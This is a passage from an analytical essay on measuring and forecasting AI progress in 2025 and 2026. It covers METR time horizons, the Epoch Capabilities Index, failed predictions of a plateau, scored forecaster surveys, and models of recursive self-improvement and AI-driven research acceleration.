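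The original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months. Both news reports say it showed four months, a figure that comes from later models and would make the new 3.6 months look like a slight acceleration. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the 131 and 89 days in the table, so it gives no clear sign of either a slowdown or a further speed-up.

The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Week-long horizons on tasks with clear answers therefore can't be assumed to hold for other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on benchmarks as on OpenAI's internal work.

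### Errors in the human times

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) in the equation, where t is the human time, with a curve that could rise more steeply in some places than in others.

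The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI on average. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their method did better than METR's best method on all 12 scores they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those systems fell outside METR's 95% ranges.

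This doesn't undermine the upward trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. Their method also estimates each system's ability directly, and those estimates, once rescaled, almost matched METR's chart. METR's trend therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

The flat stretch does matter for longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily there. If two-day and two-week tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability could move the measured horizon from days to weeks, and a forecaster might mistake the jump for a takeoff. Where difficulty rises steeply with task length, progress could look like saturation in the same way.

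The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured time, so METR used an expert's estimate. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. Their uncertainty ranges widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

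The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

An error in the human completion times would change the slope of the trend line if it grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would underestimate how long typical experts take. Going from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 9.2 doublings. If the week-long tasks would take typical experts two weeks, and the times for short tasks are right, it takes 10.2 doublings, and the true doubling time is about 10% shorter. An error would have to be much larger to turn exponential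 growth into a plateau.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because weak models score near zero on them and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It links them through models tested on several benchmarks, much as ships and buoys in the same waters linked the two sets of sea temperatures. The method extends Rasch's model from single questions to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

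The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, in October 2024. Epoch AI later separated the models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

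Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though the estimated break in April came five months before the first of them. If scores jump and then rise faster, the best fit with two connected straight lines puts the bend somewhat before the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found both a jump and a faster rise. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, including the index and METR's time horizon, and backtested each curve on forecasts up to six months ahead.

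Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts of the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. In this benchmark, models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend.

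The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work. One cause of the acceleration is also temporary. Developers could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing capacity while it used only a small share of training computation, but they can't keep doing so as that share grows.

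The index had not slowed by November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. Bogaart and colleagues describe this score as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Extending June's record of 162 at 14 points a year gives about 168. The six-point gap is noticeable, but it's too early to call it a second break because the uncertainty in a single score is often about three points either way.

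Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). To say that AI is speeding up, a forecaster needs a scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree means the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has such a scale. The objection is sound for any one index, because stretching the scale can turn a bend into a straight line. It is weaker when three measures with different units start rising faster at about the same time, although all three depend on similar skills.

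A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by predicting the score on a fixed date instead of the rate of growth. From 174 in November 2026, the record would reach about 190 by the end of 2027 if it grew by 14 points a year, and about 183 if it grew at the pre-break pace of 8 points a year.

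## How have forecasts of slower AI progress fared?

Since 2022, critics and researchers have repeatedly said that AI progress was levelling off. They had usually identified a real problem, but better models arrived within months. Forecasters who made numerical predictions also tended to underestimate AI's test scores, though not its effect on the economy.

### Three announced plateaus

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind language models. Marcus pointed out that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, invented facts and gave dangerous advice. He argued that scaling laws described how well models predict words rather than how well they understand them, and that these laws might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He expected progress to require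 systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Models then improved quickly with much the same method. On METR's original tasks, an OpenAI model from the month of the essay had a time horizon of about 36 seconds, and GPT-4 reached about five minutes a year later. Marcus was right that models would keep inventing facts. He was also partly right about symbols, since today's systems use calculators, program code and proof checkers. But neural networks learned to use these tools without a redesign. The lithography experts of 1977 made a similar mistake when they listed the weaknesses of optics and left little room for future improvements.

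In November 2024, doubts about AI progress came from inside the industry. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. The report about Orion seems to have been accurate. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers that July, because a much cheaper model did about as well.

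But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before these reports. In December 2024 its successor, o3, raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, from 2% to about 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Anyone who concluded from Orion that AI as a whole was levelling off made the same mistake as a forecaster in 1939 who took the limit of propellers to be the limit of aircraft. The claim about pretraining may also have been too strong, since in November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google, credited better pretraining with part of the large improvement in Gemini 3.

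GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The software that chose between its faster and slower versions failed on the first day. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a standard programming test, compared with 69.1% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Within a week, The New Yorker ran an article headlined "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

GPT-5 was on trend. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from GPT-4's five minutes, which is a doubling about every six months. The critics were right that it was only a modest advance on o3, but o3 was less than four months old and already had a horizon of about an hour and a half. In experiments by Wagenaar and Timmers, people likewise perceived less growth when they saw the same rise divided into more points. By late November, Claude Opus 4.5 had more than doubled GPT-5's horizon.

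In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved towards their view of AI because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood the view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly because people and institutions take a long time to adopt it, and the pace of adoption doesn't depend on one model's scores.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

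In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania gave the case for a plateau a mathematical form. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025 and fitted a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The best-fitting sigmoid had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These values must be in squared minutes, so the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

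Much of that difference comes from the scale. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons in their original units, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. On the original scale, a 20% error on GPT-5 counts roughly 700 times as much as a 20% error on GPT-4, so the sigmoid's fit depends mainly on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

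The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of a little over an hour and a half. Since a logistic curve's inflection point lies at half its ceiling, the fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours. The newest model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. But seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate's 95% range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so it was a reason to doubt the implied ceiling but didn't rule that ceiling out.

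The second model in the paper is more interesting, because it separates two sources of progress:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Each follows its own logistic curve over time. On this account, progress came from bigger models and more data until they became too expensive, and then from reasoning. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

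Ge and colleagues also tried other shapes for the two terms. Logistic curves gave a mean squared error of 204, splines (flexible curves) 512, and exponentials 2,875. The exponential version could have done at least as well as METR's own curve, which scored 340, because it becomes that curve when the reasoning term is set to zero. Its error was more than eight times larger because they fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored it on minutes. The errors in this comparison therefore partly reflect what each curve was fitted to.

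The paper proves that a product of several evenly spaced logistic curves keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off. The proof assumes that every component has a ceiling, so it can't show that the components of AI progress have one. Splitting the trend by technique is a good idea, as it was for disk drives. But all the data on reasoning models came from before the estimated inflection point of June 2026, and data from that part of a curve can't determine its ceiling.

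Ge and colleagues acknowledged that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and they considered continued growth plausible too. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They thought continued growth would depend on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they left it to people who know the field to judge whether one would come.

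### What the next models did

The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have reached just under six hours by then. The model's reasoning term would have been at about half its ceiling, so it could at most double. Unless base ability also kept growing, the forecast horizon would therefore level off at roughly twelve hours.

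METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, with a wide range. By November, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. That is more than ten times the ceiling implied by the sigmoid and over three times the rough limit of the two-part model. METR's changes to its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, explain only a small part of the gap.

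Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. He also argued, more seriously, that someone who expects a trend to stop should model what drives it, including the growth of data centres and better algorithms, or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. This is slightly unfair, because the paper did propose a mechanism and disclaimed any rigorous forecast. But the mechanism left out chips, spending and algorithms, so it didn't explain why reasoning should begin to slow in June 2026 in particular.

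A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling looks just like an exponential, so METR isn't quite right to call the logistic a poor fit because growth in the time horizon shows no sign of slowing. METR's other reason, that early data can't determine the ceiling, is stronger. In the version of its original study titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR adds that it had only 12 frontier models, and that a two-parameter exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation. Extra parameters would probably have fitted noise.

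*Position*, the version of the sigmoid paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past. It also sensibly calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts, which could easily start with scoring the February curves on the models released since.

The paper placed its ceiling too close to the latest observation, the same error that marketing researchers found in the ceilings they fitted. The energy agency's solar outlooks repeated this error for most of two decades.

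### Forecasts with numbers and dates

Announcements that AI progress has hit a wall rarely include a figure that anyone can score, but several surveys do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored the panel's forecasts, his own and those of company leaders.

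The table combines results from Todd's review, Epoch AI's review of an earlier survey, and a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR.

| Forecaster | Quantity and date | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey median | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey median | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
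| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of the panel | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week by November 2026 |

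Epoch AI considers the survey's forecasts for 2025 mostly good, except on Cybench. The forecasts for 2026 were much worse. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, but scores came within three points of that more than three years early. Even so, he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

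These misses are not fully independent, because the same reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have forecast too low on nearly every row. The table is therefore good evidence that forecasters missed one acceleration, but much weaker evidence that they always forecast too low.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Harvey and Reimers proposed that mixing observed and usual growth in this way causes trend damping. Forecasting the halfway pace was a reasonable hedge at the time, but the forecast would be too low if the faster trend continued.

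Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is roughly true in log-odds, where the gains are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% gains only 0.2. The doubling rule fails at higher scores, since a score of 60% can't double. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate.

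Cotra published her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent faster pace was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Five weeks later METR published the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The exact number was uncertain, but of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four of those reliably. In March she wrote that agents' horizons would probably exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

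Like Todd, Cotra had given the older trend too much weight. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November, a five-hour horizon in late 2025 would grow to about 60 hours by the end of 2026. Her January forecast was less than half of that. The March guess may prove too high, which would be an example of the opposite habit of raising forecasts too far after a surge.

### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

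The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

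Forecasts made a year later were only a little better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd's own estimate for 2027 was 7%. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so the outcome alone can't show that those odds were wrong. The experts also disagreed widely about 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

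The survey dates are a poor basis for planning because the wording of the question can shift them by decades. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two should arrive at about the same time.

Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make advances that need new ideas, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The closest earlier case may be Wilbur Wright's guess in 1901, two years before he flew, that people would not fly for fifty years. He too was reasoning from disappointing results with the machines of his day.

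### Where forecasts were accurate or too high

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI use, however, has exceeded at least one forecast. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

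Forecasts of how AI will perform on real work can be too high when they are based on benchmarks. Naam found that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as those Google observed in its internal work, a slightly larger gap than at OpenAI. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Converting from one benchmark scale to another adds error to the extrapolated figures, but probably not by a factor of 41.

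Forecasts of very fast progress have also overestimated its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, AI 2027. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario was still more accurate than most slower forecasts.

Company leaders also often predicted advances too early. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), four of the five settled predictions failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by late 2025, Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected agents to join the workforce. The site picks the loudest claims, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't describe company leaders in general. Todd judges them only slightly too optimistic and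 suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Like the promoters of supersonic airliners, these leaders were also selling a product.

The fourth failure on the list dates from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Marcus opened his 2022 essay with this forecast. Software has since become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

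## Is AI progress entering a self-accelerating stage?

Most forecasters missed the acceleration in AI that began in 2024, and some now expect a much larger one. AI systems already do part of the research used to build better ones. If each improvement speeds up that research, the doubling time could keep shrinking. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It leads to a takeoff only if the gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

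### A model of the feedback

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI training methods, so that A doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computation. Its growth depends on the research effort R and on how much researchers have already discovered:

growth rate of A = cR^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant, λ is the return to extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. When AI does some of the research, however, effort rises along with A. If R is proportional to A^s, then

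growth rate of A ∝ A^(λs − β)

Growth speeds up if λs is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose A now doubles every eight months. If the exponent, λs − β, is +0.2, the doubling time falls to four months after five doublings. If it is −0.2, the doubling time rises to sixteen months, even if AI does all the research. With the positive exponent, infinitely many doublings would fit into just over five years, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop them.

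Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, develop a more general version in which computing power, data or human labour can become a bottleneck. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself without extra staff or computing power if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. If the index rises 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 over the year, while a 15% gain would multiply it by seven. But they also find that the gain per point has been growing, so it could pass the threshold soon.

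The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the same model and concludes that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The gap between the two estimates shows how poorly the inputs have been measured.

Fast progress alone does not show that AI progress is entering a self-accelerating stage. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. A doubling of the pace could therefore be a one-time increase.

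Chips and solar panels have feedback loops too. Engineers use computers to design new chips, but that feedback was too weak to keep chip density doubling without ever more researchers. In solar, customers have to buy and install more panels before the next ones get cheaper. An AI system that can do research supplies scarce research labour directly, and a company with enough chips can run many copies of it as soon as training ends.

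### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the assessment's main comparison, which is that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

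According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. METR judged that the overall speed-up could be roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

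The speed-up in public scores is close to the lower figure. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year, which is 1.4 times the earlier pace of 14 points. But companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so public scores may lag behind actual progress. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

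METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the explanation for the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

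METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, although the company was preparing to sell shares and might be suspected of exaggerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

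Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks that a doubled pace implies a far larger gain for researchers. The argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps.

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside training computation. To double the overall pace, they have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure.
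3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Such reports are weak evidence, because programmers in a 2025 METR experiment thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Estimates based on code output suggest a smaller gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and got no help with the rest. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic model to calculate that eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, then lowered the estimate to about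 2.5 to allow for less valuable code. On Cotra's assumptions, that would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Models improved between July and October, but a rise in the productivity multiplier from 2.5 to 10 in three months would be remarkable.

A tenfold gain also leaves almost no room for work that AI can't speed up. If researchers spend a tenth of their time choosing experiments and judging results, and AI doesn't help with that, they can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If they spend a fifth, the limit is five times. METR's tests suggest that AI is weak at this kind of judgement. As described earlier, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful. It is hard to train models for such work because feedback on it comes slowly.

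Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the 80% figure. METR ruled out computation for training, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli assumes that

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

To double the speed of AI progress through labour alone, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive, but they need only become twice as productive if research computation also doubles. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become faster will buy more chips for experiments, and estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is then below 50%. This objection matters because the supply of electricity, chips and money limits how long research computation can keep growing.

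### AI 2027 and its update

The best-known takeoff forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems that do research set off a takeoff during 2027. The table compares some of its milestones with what happened.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use | Passed by the end of 2025, when the best score was 72.6% |
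| Mid-2025 | 85% on a standard programming test | About 75% in August 2025 |
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up progress in algorithms by half | Plausible by May 2026 |
| Late 2026 | AI starts to replace some workers | No large effect on total employment |
| About April 2027 | AI raises the overall pace of progress 1.7-fold | Reached by November 2026, if METR is right |

The third row is a rough judgement. If algorithms account for about half of all progress, making algorithmic progress 50% faster raises the overall pace 1.25-fold, and the group assumes 1.2 for May 2026 in one of its own calculations. The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which takes METR's two estimates to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI and calculates that this is five months ahead of the scenario. So the scenario predicted the benchmark results too early and may have predicted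 the speed-up in research too late, though the speed of research can't be measured as well as benchmark results can.

That update moved the group's forecasts for the "superhuman AI researcher" much earlier. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

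Lifland and colleagues got a date of mid-to-late 2027 by extending the growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try. They got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated, and mid-2028 from employees' reports of their own productivity. These estimates agree fairly well, but several rely on the same company or on METR's estimate, which the group names as its biggest single reason for the change.

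Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. The group mainly concluded that the model was wrong. But a result this surprising, with a range that extends down to 1.3, is also some reason to doubt the measurement.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues against a takeoff by comparing benchmarks with the work of AI companies' own staff. Horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on benchmarks as at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam also gives the best benchmark horizon on 1 September as 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure is about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it matches the models, while 133 compares the best model with whatever OpenAI's staff were using.

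One of the three objections in Naam's addendum is that the Epoch index, which Naam uses to estimate the benchmark horizons, may be a poor measure for this purpose. OpenAI's figures allow a check without the index. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon at work was therefore probably two or three hours. In METR's tests, the 50% horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, which is still more than ten times as long.

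Critics also object that some of the tasks people hand to agents may be impossible. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 256 minutes and an 80% horizon of 52. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, it would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it does only on tasks of about 10 minutes. If 19% were impossible, its 80% horizon would fall below two minutes, but its 50% horizon would fall only to about 150, less than a factor of two. Impossible tasks could therefore explain nearly the whole gap at 80% success, but not the gap at 50%.

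The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and METR's assessment gives some reason to believe it. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it is approaching such a threshold. Until Anthropic publishes that data, nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents do much better on ordinary work.

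OpenAI's averages also hide large differences. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that required writing code to run finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that in September, agents needed human help on more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. That month, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of research activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

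Still, going from 23% to 46% in seven months is fast. The gain is 1.05 in log-odds, and two more gains of that size at the same pace would bring the figure to 71% by May 2027 and 87% by that December. Researchers also gave agents more complex work over the year, so progress on a fixed set of tasks may have been faster.

### Capability and economic growth

Even a takeoff in AI research might not produce an economic takeoff. In September 2026 the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas argued that a surge in AI capability need not bring double-digit economic growth. Economists usually explain such a gap by bottlenecks. When output needs several kinds of work, the kinds AI can't do eventually limit the total.

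Suppose AI can do half of the work in an economy, and output needs both halves in fixed proportions. If AI makes its half ten times as productive, and workers move to the other half, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.82

Spread over ten years, that gain adds about 6% a year. If AI does half the work and becomes a hundred times as productive at it, the factor rises only to 1.98, or about 7% a year. For AI alone to add 10% a year over a decade, it has to take over at least 61% of the work, however productive it is at that share.

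The proportions aren't really fixed, since customers can buy more of what gets cheaper, and robots could take over physical work. But the argument can hold even if AI keeps improving. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow abilities, such as optimising AI training, and the broad ones the economy needs. Narrow abilities could speed up their own improvement while the broad ones improve much more slowly.

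### Old errors on both sides

The forecasters who expect a takeoff in 2027 are extrapolating a recent surge, and their main evidence covers about a year at one company. Sequencing costs show the risk of extrapolating from a few exceptional years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning ran out of room to expand, but METR's November results did not yet show a slowdown.

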